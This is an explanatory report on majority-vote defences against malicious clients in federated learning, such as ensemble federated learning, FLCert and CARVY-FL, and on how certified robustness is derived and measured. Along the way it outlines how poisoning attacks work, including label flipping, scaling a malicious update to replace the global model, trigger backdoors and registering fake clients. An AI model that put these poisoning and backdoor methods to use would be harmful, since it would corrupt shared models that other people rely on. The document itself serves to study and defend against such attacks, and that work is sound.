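# Majority-Vote Defences Against Malicious Clients in Federated Learning, and How Their Robustness Is Measured

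## Federated learning, malicious clients and the two kinds of vote

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model across many clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks, each of which keeps its own data. Each client trains the model on its data and sends only the resulting change in the model to a central server, which combines the changes. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the approach and introduced its standard algorithm, Federated Averaging (FedAvg), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, list Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and WeBank's credit rating for small enterprises among its uses.

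The server cannot inspect the clients' data, so it cannot check that a client trained on them honestly. An attacker who controls a client can make it send any numbers. One family of defences relies on a vote. The server builds several candidate models, usually from different subsets of the clients, and then either the models vote on each prediction or the clients vote on which model to keep. Papers tend to summarise a defence's robustness in one figure, such as a tolerance of 40% malicious clients, but the same figure can rest on very different attacks and assumptions.

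### One training round

FedAvg repeats the following steps, often for thousands of rounds.

1. The server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current global model, which is a long list of numbers (the parameters).
2. Each chosen client runs stochastic gradient descent on its own data. It takes a small batch of examples, shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the error on that batch, and goes on to the next batch.
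3. The client subtracts the model it received from the model it ended with and sends the difference, its update, to the server.
4. The server averages the updates, with more weight for clients that hold more data, and adds the average to the global model.

Averaging the clients' updates makes federated learning vulnerable to a malicious client. If ten clients with equal amounts of data all send an update of +0.1 for a parameter that stands at 2.0, the average is +0.1 and the parameter moves to 2.1. If one of the ten is malicious and the attacker wants the parameter at 5.0, the average must be +3.0, so the updates must add up to 30. The nine honest clients contribute 0.9, so the malicious client sends 29.1. The attacker can do the same calculation for every parameter in the model. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that if the server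 combines updates by any fixed weighted sum with non-zero weights, a single malicious client can make the result any vector the attacker chooses.

That calculation requires knowing the other nine updates, but the attacker can do nearly as well without them. Sending 30 instead of 29.1 puts the parameter at 5.09. The attack in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) relies on this. Late in training the honest updates roughly cancel one another, so the attacker trains the model they want, takes its difference from the global model and multiplies by the number the server will divide by. The factor was 100 in the paper's experiments.

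### What malicious clients do

Cao, Jia and Gong (2021) note in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* that an attacker can compromise existing clients or inject fake ones. Creating false identities in bulk, known as a Sybil attack, can push the malicious share of clients past one half, which is the case Liu, Shan and colleagues (2024) start from in *LiD-FL*.

Once inside, the attacker can use data poisoning or model poisoning. Data poisoning changes the client's training data but leaves the training procedure alone. The simplest version is label flipping. With ten classes numbered 0 to 9, every label *l* becomes 9 − *l*, so pictures of a 3 are labelled 6. Model poisoning changes the training procedure or the update itself. The client may send random noise, reverse the sign of an honest update, or scale an update up as in the example above. Model poisoning is at least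 as powerful as data poisoning, since a client that can send any update can also send the one that poisoned data would have produced. Bagdasaryan and colleagues compared the two on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. An attacker who held 1% of the clients and used model poisoning did as well as one who held 20% and used data poisoning.

Either method can be used for untargeted or targeted attacks, a classification used in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025). An untargeted attack aims to make the model perform badly in general or to keep training from converging. A targeted attack aims to cause particular errors. The main kind is the backdoor, which makes the model give a chosen label to inputs with a chosen feature and behave normally on everything else. The feature may be a pattern of pixels that the attacker adds to the image, or something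 already in the scene. Bagdasaryan and colleagues made a model classify cars with racing stripes as birds. One malicious client, selected in one round, immediately brought the backdoor to almost 100% success. The backdoor then faded gradually over the following rounds, and accuracy on the ordinary task did not suffer. Targeted attacks may also need fewer malicious clients than untargeted ones, according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), because the attacker is trying to achieve less.

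In this report, a malicious client is one that may send anything. Much of the literature calls it a Byzantine client, after the Byzantine generals problem in distributed computing.

### Robust averages and the honest majority

The natural fix is to replace the average with a statistic that outliers cannot shift far. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed two in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. To compute the coordinate-wise median, the server takes the middle value of each parameter across the updates; with nine values of 0.1 and one of 29.1, that is 0.1. To compute the trimmed mean, it drops a fixed fraction of the values at each end and averages the rest, which again gives 0.1. Krum, proposed by Blanchard and colleagues, works on whole updates. If m of the n clients are malicious, the server adds up the squared distances from each update to its n − m − 2 nearest neighbours and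 keeps only the update with the lowest total.

All three rules fail when most clients are malicious. If six of the ten clients send 29.1, the median is 29.1, and the trimmed mean, with one value dropped at each end, is about 18. With ten clients, Krum can allow for at most three malicious ones, so the server compares each update with its five nearest neighbours. Each of the six identical malicious updates has five exact copies, so it scores zero, the best possible score. Better tuning does not remove the problem. A server with no data of its own can judge clients only by their updates, and five malicious clients can send exactly what five honest clients with different data would send. The formal conditions also require malicious clients to be a minority. In the summary by Zhang and colleagues, the median and the trimmed mean require 2m + 1 < n and Krum requires 2m + 2 < n, which for 100 clients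 means at most 49 and 48 malicious ones. Bulyan, a stricter rule built on Krum, requires n ≥ 4m + 3, which allows at most 24.

These conditions apply to the clients that take part in a given round. Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023), in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, had every client take part in every round because a random draw can contain more malicious clients than honest ones. For example, if 40 of 100 clients are malicious and the server randomly draws ten per round, at least five of the ten are malicious in about 36% of rounds.

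Robust rules can also struggle when well under half of the clients are malicious. In the A Little Is Enough attack, the malicious clients keep their updates within the normal spread of the honest ones, so none looks like an outlier, and all push in the same direction. The attack works better the more the honest updates differ, and they differ most when the data are non-IID, meaning that clients' data sets come from different distributions (one client may hold only two of ten classes). Li and colleagues tested eight rules and found that all of them did significantly worse on non-IID data, and some failed even with no malicious client present. These rules also require access to individual updates, which many federated systems hide from the server cryptographically (secure aggregation) to protect privacy.

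A robust aggregation rule can meet its theoretical guarantee and still let an attack change a prediction, because the guarantee covers the learned parameters, while a user cares about the label on a particular input. Yin and colleagues bound the error in the parameters. Their bound grows in proportion to the share of malicious clients and shrinks as each client holds more data, and for one class of problems they show that no algorithm can do better, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Suppose a toy classifier with one parameter w marks a message x as spam when w·x exceeds 1. Without an attack w is 0.50, and a theorem guarantees that malicious clients can move it by at most 0.02. A message with x = 4 is safe, since its score stays above 1.9. A message with x = 2.02 scores 1.01, so shifting w to 0.49 lets it through even though the guarantee holds. In a deep network, with millions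 of parameters and a bound whose constants are unstated, it is hard to work out which inputs are safe. This is Cao and colleagues' main objection to robust aggregation, and the reason they turned to voting.

### Subsets without an attacker

The voting schemes rely on the fact that a malicious client can spoil only the models it helps to train. Suppose the server trains many candidate models, each on a small subset of the clients. Some subsets will contain no malicious client, and the attack does not affect the models trained on those subsets, even if no one knows which subsets they are.

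How many are clean is a matter of counting. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k clients out of n, and C(n − m, k) ways to choose them from the honest clients only. A random subset is therefore clean with probability

C(n − m, k) / C(n, k).

With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and subsets of ten, this is 80/100 × 79/99 × … × 71/91, or about 9.5%. Four clients in five are honest, yet fewer than one subset in ten is free of attackers. The size of the subset makes all the difference:

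| Clients per subset (k) | Clean subsets when 20 of 100 clients are malicious |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 50.8% |
| 5 | 31.9% |
| 10 | 9.5% |

At k = 1, the share of clean models is the share of honest clients. At k = 3, just over half of the subsets are clean, and from k = 4 fewer than half are. The share of malicious clients matters just as much. With 20 malicious clients among 1,000, about 82% of subsets of ten are clean.

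This favours the smallest possible subsets, but small subsets make poor models. If a model is trained on data from a single client that holds only two of ten classes, it has no basis for recognising the other eight. McMahan and colleagues illustrated the benefit of pooling by training two digit-recognition models from the same starting point on separate sets of 600 images. The plain average of the two models had a much lower error over the full training set than either model alone. The designer of a voting scheme therefore has to balance the accuracy of each candidate model against the chance that it is clean, and non-IID data worsen this trade-off.

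The clean-subset probability is also pessimistic, because it treats every model that a malicious client helped train as wrong, though a clumsy attack may leave many of those models giving correct answers. A guarantee against every possible attack requires this pessimism. Against one particular attack in an experiment, however, the probability can greatly underestimate robustness, which is why voting schemes often perform better in tests than their proofs guarantee.

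### Label votes and model votes

In a label vote, the server keeps all the candidate models and gives each input the label they predict most often. Cao and colleagues proposed this for random subsets of clients that may overlap. *CARVY-FL* (2026) treats the case of separate groups, where each client belongs to at most one group and can therefore spoil at most one vote. With overlapping subsets, each client belongs to k/n of all possible subsets, so in the running example each malicious client helps train a tenth of the models. Clients do not vote in either version, so a malicious client can influence the result only through training. The drawback is that every prediction requires running every model.

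A model vote takes place during training. The clients receive several candidate models, test them on their own data and vote on which to keep. A malicious client can do harm first through its update and then through its vote.

A label vote is safe against any attack only if the models from clean subsets outnumber the rest, so a clean share of 9.5% is far too low. A model vote needs only one good candidate, provided that the voters can recognise it and their votes carry enough weight. If the server draws 20 random subsets of ten from the same 100 clients, the chance that at least one subset is clean is about 86%.

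Under a plain majority vote, malicious clients win once they are the majority, so the defence still needs an honest majority. Liu and colleagues avoid this limit in LiD-FL by keeping a list of models instead of choosing a single winner. In each round, the server sends one model from the list to a randomly chosen client for training, adds the result to the list, asks all clients to vote for the best model, and deletes the one with the fewest votes. The list must have at least 1/γ places, rounded down, where γ is the honest share. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are honest and the list has five places, so each vote is among six models. If the honest clients agree, their favourite has 20 votes. To get it deleted, the malicious clients would have to give each of the other five models at least 20 votes, which takes 100 votes, and they have only 80. At least one sound model therefore survives an 80%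 malicious share. The output is still a list, so each client must use its own data to pick a model from it.

### Who holds the data for checking

To recognise a good model one needs examples on which to try it. I will call... 

these examples verification data. Defences differ in who has them, and the difference matters more to a robustness figure than almost anything else in the design.

Some defences assume that nobody has trusted data. These include the median, the trimmed mean, Krum, and the label vote of Cao and colleagues, in which the server counts labels without learning whether they are correct. They require the least of the system, and they depend entirely on having enough honest clients, or enough subsets of clients with no malicious member.

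Other defences, such as LiD-FL, rely on verification data held by the clients. Honest clients already have data, so this is easy to arrange, and nothing private leaves the device. But malicious clients can report any result that helps the attacker, and an honest client can judge a model only on the kind of data it holds. A client with data from two of ten classes may well vote for a model that is useless on the other eight. Liu and colleagues prove convergence for the easier case, in which all clients' data come from the same distribution.

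The remaining option is for the server to hold verification data. In FLTrust, the server keeps a small clean data set and compares each client's update with one computed on that set. A trusted server with good data does not need many honest clients. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) describes a server that ranks updates by its own loss function and uses only the best ones, assuming each round has at least one honest client. In *MUDGUARD*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) object that a server with such data violates the basic premise of federated learning, that clients do not share their data. Liu and colleagues add that a representative set can be hard to gather.

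The test set is separate from all of this. It is the clean labelled data that researchers use to measure the result afterwards. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. In a typical experiment, researchers divide the training images among simulated clients and keep the test images back. Every experiment needs a test set, even if the defence uses no verification data. If the defence uses the test images to choose among candidates, it relies on information that no deployed system would have, and the reported accuracy is too high.

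### Accuracy under attack and attack success rate

Accuracy under attack is the fraction of clean test inputs that the final model, or the vote, labels correctly after training with malicious clients present. If 9,000 of 10,000 test images are labelled correctly, it is 90%. The figure means little without the same system's accuracy when there is no attack, since a defence may itself reduce accuracy.

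This measure reveals little about backdoors, because a good backdoor barely changes how the model labels ordinary inputs. Researchers therefore also report the attack success rate, the fraction of attacked inputs that receive the label the attacker wanted. If the attacker wants "bird" and the model gives that label to 970 of 1,000 images with the trigger, the rate is 97%. A low rate is good for the defence, but it doesn't always fall to zero when an attack fails. In one experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, a failed attack still scored 10% because a tenth of the images were birds to begin with. The rate also depends on which attacked inputs are tested. For their striped cars and similar backdoors, they used 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of just three photographs.

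Both measures cover only the attacks that the researchers ran. Zhang and colleagues tested 15 attacks against 17 defences and found that the most damaging untargeted attacks on MNIST were subtle ones such as A Little Is Enough, while plain random noise and sign flipping were among the worst on CIFAR-10. A defence tested only against attacks that do little damage on its data set can therefore look much stronger than it is. Certified accuracy, which *CARVY-FL* and Cao and colleagues use, is a proved lower bound on accuracy under any attack by up to m malicious clients. It is usually well below the accuracy measured when the same scheme is tested.

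## Random overlapping subsets: ensemble federated learning

The label vote of Cao and colleagues grew out of bagging, a technique that trains many models on random samples of one data set and has them vote. In *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) proved that the predicted label for an input stays the same as long as an attacker alters, deletes or inserts no more than a computable number of training examples. With 100 such examples, they could guarantee a correct label for 91.1% of MNIST test images. A guarantee that limits the number of poisoned examples is of little use in federated learning, because a single malicious client can poison as many of its own examples as it likes. Cao and colleagues therefore sampled clients instead of examples, and called the method ensemble federated learning.

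### Building the ensemble

1. The server draws k of the n clients at random.
2. It trains a model on those clients alone, using any federated learning algorithm. This is the base algorithm, for instance FedAvg.
3. It repeats both steps until it has N models. A client may land in several subsets, or in none.
4. To label an input, the server runs all N models and returns the label that most of them predict.

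There are C(n, k) possible subsets, and in principle each one yields a model. The label probability p_i is the share of all these models that predict label i for a given input. If y is the winning label and z is the runner-up, the gap p_y − p_z is the vote margin as a fraction of the number of models, and the guarantee depends on it.

### Deriving the certificate

For example, with six clients and subsets of two, there are 15 models, and each client helps train five of them. Suppose 13 models vote for y and two vote for z. An attacker who controls one client can corrupt five models, and at worst all five switch from y to z. y still wins, 8 to 7. If the vote had started at 12 to 3, y would have lost, 7 to 8. Each switch reduces y's lead by two votes, so five switches reduce it by ten, and y is safe only if it started with a lead of more than ten.

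The general argument has the same steps.

1. If m clients are malicious, the clean-subset formula gives the fraction of subsets that they touch, t = 1 − C(n − m, k)/C(n, k).
2. Models from untouched subsets vote as they did before the attack.
3. Nothing is known about the other models, so the proof allows for the worst case, in which every one of them voted y before the attack and votes z after it. (Spreading the stolen votes over several labels would help the attacker less.)
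4. The winner's label probability falls to p_y − t and the runner-up's rises to p_z + t.
5. The label y survives if p_y − t > p_z + t, which rearranges to

p_y − p_z > 2 − 2·C(n − m, k)/C(n, k).

The main setting of Cao and colleagues has 1,000 clients and subsets of ten. If 20 clients are malicious, 81.6% of the subsets are clean and the required gap is about 0.37. When the votes are split between two labels, the winner needs just over 68% of them.

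The inequality also limits how many malicious clients the certificate can tolerate. The gap is at most 1, when every model agrees, so the certificate fails once half of the subsets contain a malicious client. With 66 malicious clients, 50.4% of the subsets are clean, and with 67, only 49.8% are. Even a unanimous vote therefore can't be certified against more than 66 malicious clients, or 6.6% of the total. As a fraction of all clients, this limit barely depends on n. For large n it is close to 1 − 2^(−1/k), which for k = 10 is 6.7% whether there are a thousand clients or a million.

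### What the theorems guarantee

Theorem 1 makes this argument a guarantee that holds with estimated label probabilities. Suppose the server has a lower bound on p_y and an upper bound on the probability of every other label, and the lower bound is at least as large as the upper one. The ensemble then gives the input the label y as long as at most m* clients are malicious, where m* is the largest m (up to n − k) for which the gap between the two bounds exceeds 2 − 2·C(n − m, k)/C(n, k). The full theorem rounds both bounds to multiples of 1/C(n, k), the only values a label probability can take. The rounding matters when there are only a few clients, but it makes no practical difference with 1,000 clients and subsets of ten, where there are about 2.6 × 10^23 subsets.

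The number m* is specific to each input. An image on which nearly all models agree may keep its label against 50 malicious clients, while a single malicious client may be enough to change the label of an ambiguous image. The theorem holds for any base algorithm and any differences between the clients' data. It also covers every attack, including future ones, because the derivation assumes that the attacker fully controls any model whose training includes a malicious client.

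Theorem 1 guarantees only that the attack does not change the predicted label, which may still be wrong. If most of the honestly trained models classify a 4 as a 9, the certified label is 9.

The argument also works in reverse, so an operator can apply it with only the votes of a system that may already be under attack. If the observed gap exceeds the threshold for m and at most m clients are malicious, honest training would have produced the same winner, because the attack cannot have moved the gap by more than the threshold.

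A further theorem states that the bound is tight. For any number of malicious clients above m*, some base algorithm satisfies the same two probability bounds but makes the ensemble change its label or end in a tie. No proof that relies only on those bounds can therefore raise m*. However, the base algorithm in this theorem is a mathematical construction designed to produce the failure. The theorem does not show that FedAvg behaves this way or that any known attack could cause the failure, so a real system need not fail at m* + 1. A larger certificate would require some knowledge of how the base algorithm responds to poisoning. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) list the lack of such knowledge as a limitation of *FLCert*, the extended version of the scheme.

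### Estimating the vote from a few hundred models

Training all 10^23 models is infeasible, so the server trains N of them on randomly drawn subsets and treats their votes as a random sample. The number of models that predict y, N_y, follows a binomial distribution with N trials and success probability p_y. The Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to put a confidence limit on a proportion, then gives a lower bound on p_y. For the runner-up, the server uses 1 minus that lower bound, as if every vote not cast for y had gone to one other label. This is pessimistic when those votes are spread over nine digits.

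The bound can be wrong, because an unlucky draw may make y look more popular than it is. Cao and colleagues therefore limit the probability that at least one certificate in the whole test set is wrong to α, which is 0.001 in their main experiments. They divide α equally among the test inputs, so each of the 10,000 MNIST test images gets an error allowance of one in ten million. With an allowance this small, the lower bound on p_y is only (10^−7)^(1/500), or 0.968, even when all 500 models agree. The certified gap is then 0.937 instead of 1, which reduces the maximum number of malicious clients that any image's certificate can cover from 66 to 60.

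If the lower bound on p_y is at most one half, the server abstains because it can't confidently identify y as the true winner. With 500 models and the same allowance, it abstains whenever the leading label has fewer than 309 votes. The next table shows how many votes the leading label needs for each certificate in this setting.

| Malicious clients (of 1,000) | Clean subsets (k = 10) | Required gap | Votes needed from 500 models |
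|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 309 |
| 10 | 90.4% | 0.19 | 355 |
| 20 | 81.6% | 0.37 | 395 |
| 40 | 66.4% | 0.67 | 459 |
| 60 | 53.7% | 0.93 | 500 |
| 66 | 50.4% | 0.99 | out of reach |

At 20 malicious clients, 342 votes out of 500 would be enough for certification if the label probabilities were known exactly. About 53 more are needed because the probabilities are estimated from a sample. Training more models reduces the effect of sampling error, but slowly. A unanimous vote certifies at most 42 malicious clients with 100 models, 60 with 500 and 63 with 1,000, and it would take nearly 4,500 models to reach 66.

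### Certified accuracy in the experiments

Certified accuracy at m, written CA@m, is the fraction of test inputs that the ensemble labels correctly and for which m* is at least m. An abstention counts as a failure. If 8,800 of 10,000 test images receive the right label and a certificate for 20 or more malicious clients, CA@20 is 88%. Researchers compute it from a run without an attack, because the theorem accounts for everything an attacker could do to the votes. For backdoors, they first add the trigger to the test images, then count certificates the same way.

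Cao and colleagues report that 88% for MNIST, with the training images divided among 1,000 clients, FedAvg as the base algorithm, k = 10 and N = 500. Together with the table, it implies that about 395 or more of the 500 models voted for the correct digit on 88% of the test images. Certified accuracy reaches zero at 61 malicious clients, which is the calculated limit for 500 models. The point where the curve reaches zero therefore depends on k, N and α, and would be the same for a perfect digit classifier. The curve measures how well the models agree only at smaller numbers of malicious clients.

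Certified accuracy puts ordinary FedAvg at a built-in disadvantage. A single FedAvg model is more accurate than the ensemble when there is no attack, but its certified accuracy is zero as soon as one client is malicious, because that client can set the model to anything. A zero means that one malicious client could ruin FedAvg, though it may not in practice.

Cao and colleagues' other data set, Human Activity Recognition (HAR), comes from 30 people who carried smartphones during six activities, such as walking, standing and lying down. The task is to identify the activity from the sensor readings, and each person is one client. With k = 2 there are only 435 possible pairs, so the researchers trained a model for every pair. The label probabilities are therefore exact, so the results need no confidence level and the server never has to abstain for lack of evidence. Certified accuracy stays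 above zero with up to eight malicious clients and is zero at nine. The limit again follows from the number of clean pairs, since eight malicious clients leave 231 of the 435 clean, just over half, and nine leave 210, which is less than half.

Eight out of 30 is 27%, against 6% on MNIST. The difference comes from the smaller subsets used on the activity data, so the scheme is not four times as robust there.

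Certified accuracy on MNIST rises with N and with α, because using more models or allowing a higher probability of error brings the estimated gap closer to the true one. α matters only slightly. When 500 models vote unanimously, raising α from 0.001 to 0.01 increases the number of malicious clients the vote can provably tolerate from 60 to 61, so an operator who chooses a small α loses very little certified robustness.

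### Choosing the subset size

The choice of k matters far more than either N or α. For 1,000 clients and exact label probabilities, the ceilings are these:

| Clients per subset (k) | Most malicious clients a unanimous vote can certify | Training images per MNIST subset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 499 | 60 |
| 2 | 292 | 120 |
| 5 | 129 | 300 |
| 10 | 66 | 600 |
| 20 | 33 | 1,200 |
| 50 | 13 | 3,000 |

The last column shows the drawback of small subsets. With 60,000 training images spread evenly over 1,000 clients, a model for a pair of clients learns ten digits from 120 images. Such models make more mistakes and, worse for the certificate, they make different mistakes on the same image, which lowers p_y and narrows the gap. When Cao and colleagues increased k, accuracy without an attack rose, but certified accuracy fell to zero at a smaller number of malicious clients. The choice of k should therefore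 depend on how many malicious clients the designer expects. Five among the thousand and a hundred call for different values, and at k = 10 no certificate can cover a hundred.

This trade-off is less severe on MNIST because a model can learn to read digits tolerably well from a few hundred examples. Tasks that need more data require a larger k before the individual models are accurate enough for their votes to be useful, and the larger k lowers the ceiling.

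### What FLCert-P changes

FLCert has two variants, FLCert-D and FLCert-P. FLCert-D puts each client in a single group. FLCert-P (P for "probabilistic") is ensemble federated learning with the same inequality and theorem, and differs only in details and in how it was tested.

FLCert-P fixes the seed of the random number generator used in training. Without a fixed seed, two training runs on the same ten clients can produce models that disagree about an image, because training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples. The proof requires a subset with no malicious clients to vote exactly as it would have without the attack, and fixing the seed ensures this. If several labels tie for the most votes, FLCert-P picks one of them at random.

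The experiments in the FLCert paper also use smaller subsets, with k set to n/N so that each client helps train one model on average. On MNIST, with 1,000 clients and 500 models, this reduces k from ten to two. The maximum number of malicious clients that can be tolerated, given exact label probabilities, rises from 66 to 292. With 500 sampled models, a unanimous vote certifies up to 270. The theorem has not changed, so most of the gain comes from the smaller k.

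Tying k to N works badly when there are few clients. The researchers used 100 clients and 20 models for CIFAR-10, and 30 clients and 15 models for HAR. FLCert-P could not certify against a single malicious client on either dataset, which they attribute to inaccurate estimates. With an error allowance of one in ten million per image, a unanimous vote of 20 models proves only that p_y is at least 0.45, so the server has to abstain on every image, however good the models are. To return any label, it would need 24 unanimous models on CIFAR-10 and 22 on HAR, which has a smaller test set.

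When the researchers raised N to 500 on HAR and kept k = 2, certified accuracy stayed above zero with up to eight malicious clients, as in the earlier study. There are only 435 possible pairs of clients, so 500 random draws must include repeats. Training on every pair once would have required less computation and given an exact result instead of an estimate.

FLCert-P gave certificates on the Reddit data set, where each of 80,000 users is a client and the task is to predict the next word in their posts. With 500 models, each subset holds 160 users. At that subset size, the certificate can cover at most about 345 malicious users, or 0.43% of the total, even if the label probabilities are known exactly.

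FLCert also tests other base algorithms on MNIST. Cao and colleagues reduced N to 200 for these tests, giving subsets of five, because Krum, the median and the trimmed mean are undefined for two clients. Certified accuracy was similar with FedAvg, the median and the trimmed mean. It was lower with Krum, which keeps one client's update in each round and discards the other four. It was highest with FLTrust when few clients were malicious, but FLTrust had 100 clean training examples on the server, so this result does not apply to defences without verification data.

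The same models were then tested under actual attacks. A single global model did as well as the ensemble or better when few or no clients were malicious, but the ensemble did better as the number of malicious clients grew. FLTrust was again the exception and resisted the attacks well with or without a vote. For FedAvg, the untargeted attack forced the combined update to zero, so any model with a malicious client in its subset learned nothing. This is milder than the worst case in the proof, where every corrupted model votes for the runner-up. An untrained model votes for whatever label its starting parameters favour, which on most images is not the runner-up.

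### The subsets that the server actually drew

The theorem concerns the vote of all possible subsets, in which every client has the same influence. A real server predicts with only the N subsets it drew, so some clients have more influence than others. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, analysed this case for ordinary bagging, where the units are training examples. Once the subsets are fixed, any guarantee must cover fewer poisoned examples than the smallest number needed to reach more than half of the models.

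The same reasoning applies to clients. If a server draws 500 subsets of ten from 1,000 clients, the average client is in five subsets, but by chance about 30 clients are in ten or more. An attacker who knew the draw and could choose which clients to compromise would target these. By a rough calculation, fewer than 30 well-chosen clients would reach more than half of the 500 models, though a unanimous vote is certified against 60 malicious clients. The two figures are consistent because the certificate describes the full collection of possible subsets. In deployment, the server would have to keep the draw secret, or make it only after the attacker can no longer choose which clients to control. Chen and colleagues address this problem in bagging by assigning examples to subsets with a hash function, which caps the number of models any one example can affect.

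Their analysis also shows that certified accuracy can be too pessimistic. This metric treats each test input separately, as if the attacker could choose a new set of malicious clients for every image. A real attacker has to choose one set for the whole test set, and the clients whose models support the correct label on one image may be irrelevant to the next. Chen and colleagues argue that certified accuracy therefore often greatly understates how many predictions would survive a single attack.

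### Training cost and central control

Each client helps train kN/n models on average, which is five in the first MNIST experiment and 29 in the exact HAR experiment. *CRFL* (2021), which proposes a rival certificate for a single model, objects that the ensemble requires hundreds of federated models and gives guarantees only for whole clients, whereas its own certificate also covers changes to individual examples or features. Cao and colleagues reply in the FLCert paper that CRFL's guarantee applies to one particular backdoor attack and holds only if malicious clients keep changes to their data within set limits. The two certificates cover different threats, and CRFL's score of zero in FLCert's comparison was measured under FLCert's threat model.

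Training many models need not mean much work for each client. In the MNIST experiments, a model for all 1,000 clients took about 1,000 rounds to converge, while a model for one small group took fewer than 100 because it had far less data to fit. A client that takes part in a tenth of 1,000 rounds for the single model does the same amount of work as one that takes part in all 100 rounds for its one group. This holds only when kN = n, the setting that left FLCert-P with too few models on CIFAR-10 and HAR. *CARVY-FL* rejects overlapping groups partly because training many models takes so much work, and partly because their certified accuracy can be low when few clients are malicious. FLCert's results support the second reason, since on MNIST and Reddit FLCert-D did better against few malicious clients and FLCert-P did better against many.

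Prediction takes more storage and compute, since the server has to store N models and run all of them on every input. Cao and colleagues consider this acceptable because the models can run in parallel and 500 of them are enough. That is true for a digit classifier, but a phone can't hold 500 models if one already fills its memory. Voting on the server instead would mean sending the user's input there, which federated learning was meant to avoid.

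The scheme also needs a server that decides which clients train together, keeps the models separate, and can tell clients apart. Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Inference*, study a setting where clients arrive with models they have already trained. They observe that voting defences of this kind don't fit that setting, because they typically assume fixed client identities or some control over training. The reliance on identities is the weaker point, because the certificate covers only a fixed number of malicious clients, and an attacker who can easily register new ones can exceed it. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, raise this objection against provable defences in general, including FLCert, which Gong co-authored.

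## Separate groups: FLCert-D and CARVY-FL

FLCert-D puts each client in exactly one group, so Cao and colleagues can derive its guarantee just by counting votes. CARVY-FL uses the same vote but forms the groups differently, because random groups do badly when each client holds only a few classes.

### Grouping by hash

FLCert-D has three steps.

1. The server applies a hash function to each client's user ID. The function turns the ID into a number from 1 to G that looks random but never changes for that ID. Clients with the same number form a group.
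2. Each group trains one model, using any federated learning algorithm with a fixed random seed.
3. The models vote on each input. If several labels tie, the one with the lowest class number wins.

A client receives its ID at registration and cannot change it, so it cannot move to another group. An attacker who registers fake clients in bulk could keep only those that land in useful groups, but this does not weaken the guarantee, which already assumes the worst possible placement.

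The idea comes from centralised training. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split a training set into separate parts by hashing each example, trained a classifier on each part and had the classifiers vote. They required each example's part to depend only on that example, because otherwise an attacker who altered one example could move others between parts and affect several votes. FLCert-D meets the same condition for clients, since a client's group depends only on its own ID.

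### The certificate for separate groups

Suppose that without an attack label y wins with n_y votes and the runner-up z has n_z.

1. If m clients are malicious, they belong to at most m groups.
2. Every other group contains the same clients as before. Because its random seed is fixed, it trains the same model and casts the same vote.
3. In the worst case, all m affected groups switch from y to z, which leaves y with n_y − m votes and z with n_z + m.
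4. The vote margin, n_y − n_z, therefore falls by at most 2m. The label y survives if the margin was larger than 2m. If it was exactly 2m, the vote ends in a tie, which y wins only if it has the lower class number.

The largest number of malicious clients that the input can withstand is therefore

m* = ⌊(n_y − n_z − t) / 2⌋,

where t is 1 if z has a lower class number than y, and 0 otherwise. The brackets mean rounding down.

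For example, 14 of 20 models label an image 7, four label it 1 and two choose other digits. The margin is 10. Four malicious clients can reduce the vote to 10–8, and 7 still wins. Five can make it 9–9, and the tie goes to 1, the smaller label. If the four votes for 1 had been for 9 instead, 7 would win that tie, and the prediction would be safe against five malicious clients.

The margin cannot exceed G, so no input is safe against more than G/2 malicious clients. With 20 groups, a unanimous vote for 0 withstands ten malicious clients, but a unanimous vote for any other digit withstands only nine, because ten could produce a tie with 0, and 0 wins ties. About a tenth of the test images are zeros, so certified accuracy is at most about 10% at m = 10 and 0% at m = 11.

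The certificate compares votes on the same input with and without malicious clients in training, but a backdoor attack also changes the input by adding a trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the protection extends to backdoors only if the trigger does not work on models trained without poisoned data. Cao and colleagues checked this by computing certified accuracy on images with the trigger. They found it similar to the accuracy on ordinary images, which they attribute to the small size of most triggers.

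### Separate groups and overlapping subsets compared

In FLCert-D each client helps train exactly one model, while in FLCert-P, the overlapping variant, the number varies from client to client. FLCert-D also counts the complete vote instead of estimating it from a sample, so its certificates hold with certainty and the server never abstains.

Using separate groups matters most when there are few models. A unanimous FLCert-D vote withstands at least nine malicious clients out of 100 on CIFAR-10 (20 models) and seven out of 30 on the activity data (15 models), where FLCert-P could not certify robustness against even one.

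With many models, the better variant depends on the number of malicious clients. The table shows how many votes the leading label needs from 500 models when there are 1,000 clients (two per model on average) and only two labels receive votes. The FLCert-P figures use the same error allowance as before.

| Malicious clients (of 1,000) | Votes needed, FLCert-D | Votes needed, FLCert-P |
|---|---|---|
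| 20 | 270 | 328 |
| 100 | 350 | 398 |
| 200 | 450 | 468 |
| 240 | 490 | 489 |
| 260 | out of reach | 497 |

FLCert-D needs one more vote than shown if the runner-up has the lower class number. It needs fewer votes than FLCert-P over most of the range because it has no sampling error. FLCert-P can tolerate more malicious clients because some random subsets contain two of them, which together spoil only one model. The certificate for separate groups must cover the worst case, in which every malicious client is in a different group. For large subsets of k clients, the maximum share of malicious clients is about 0.69/k with random overlap and 0.5/k with separate groups.

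Overlap can be fixed instead of random. For centralised training, *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) reuses each example in a fixed pattern, which gives stronger guarantees than keeping the parts separate.

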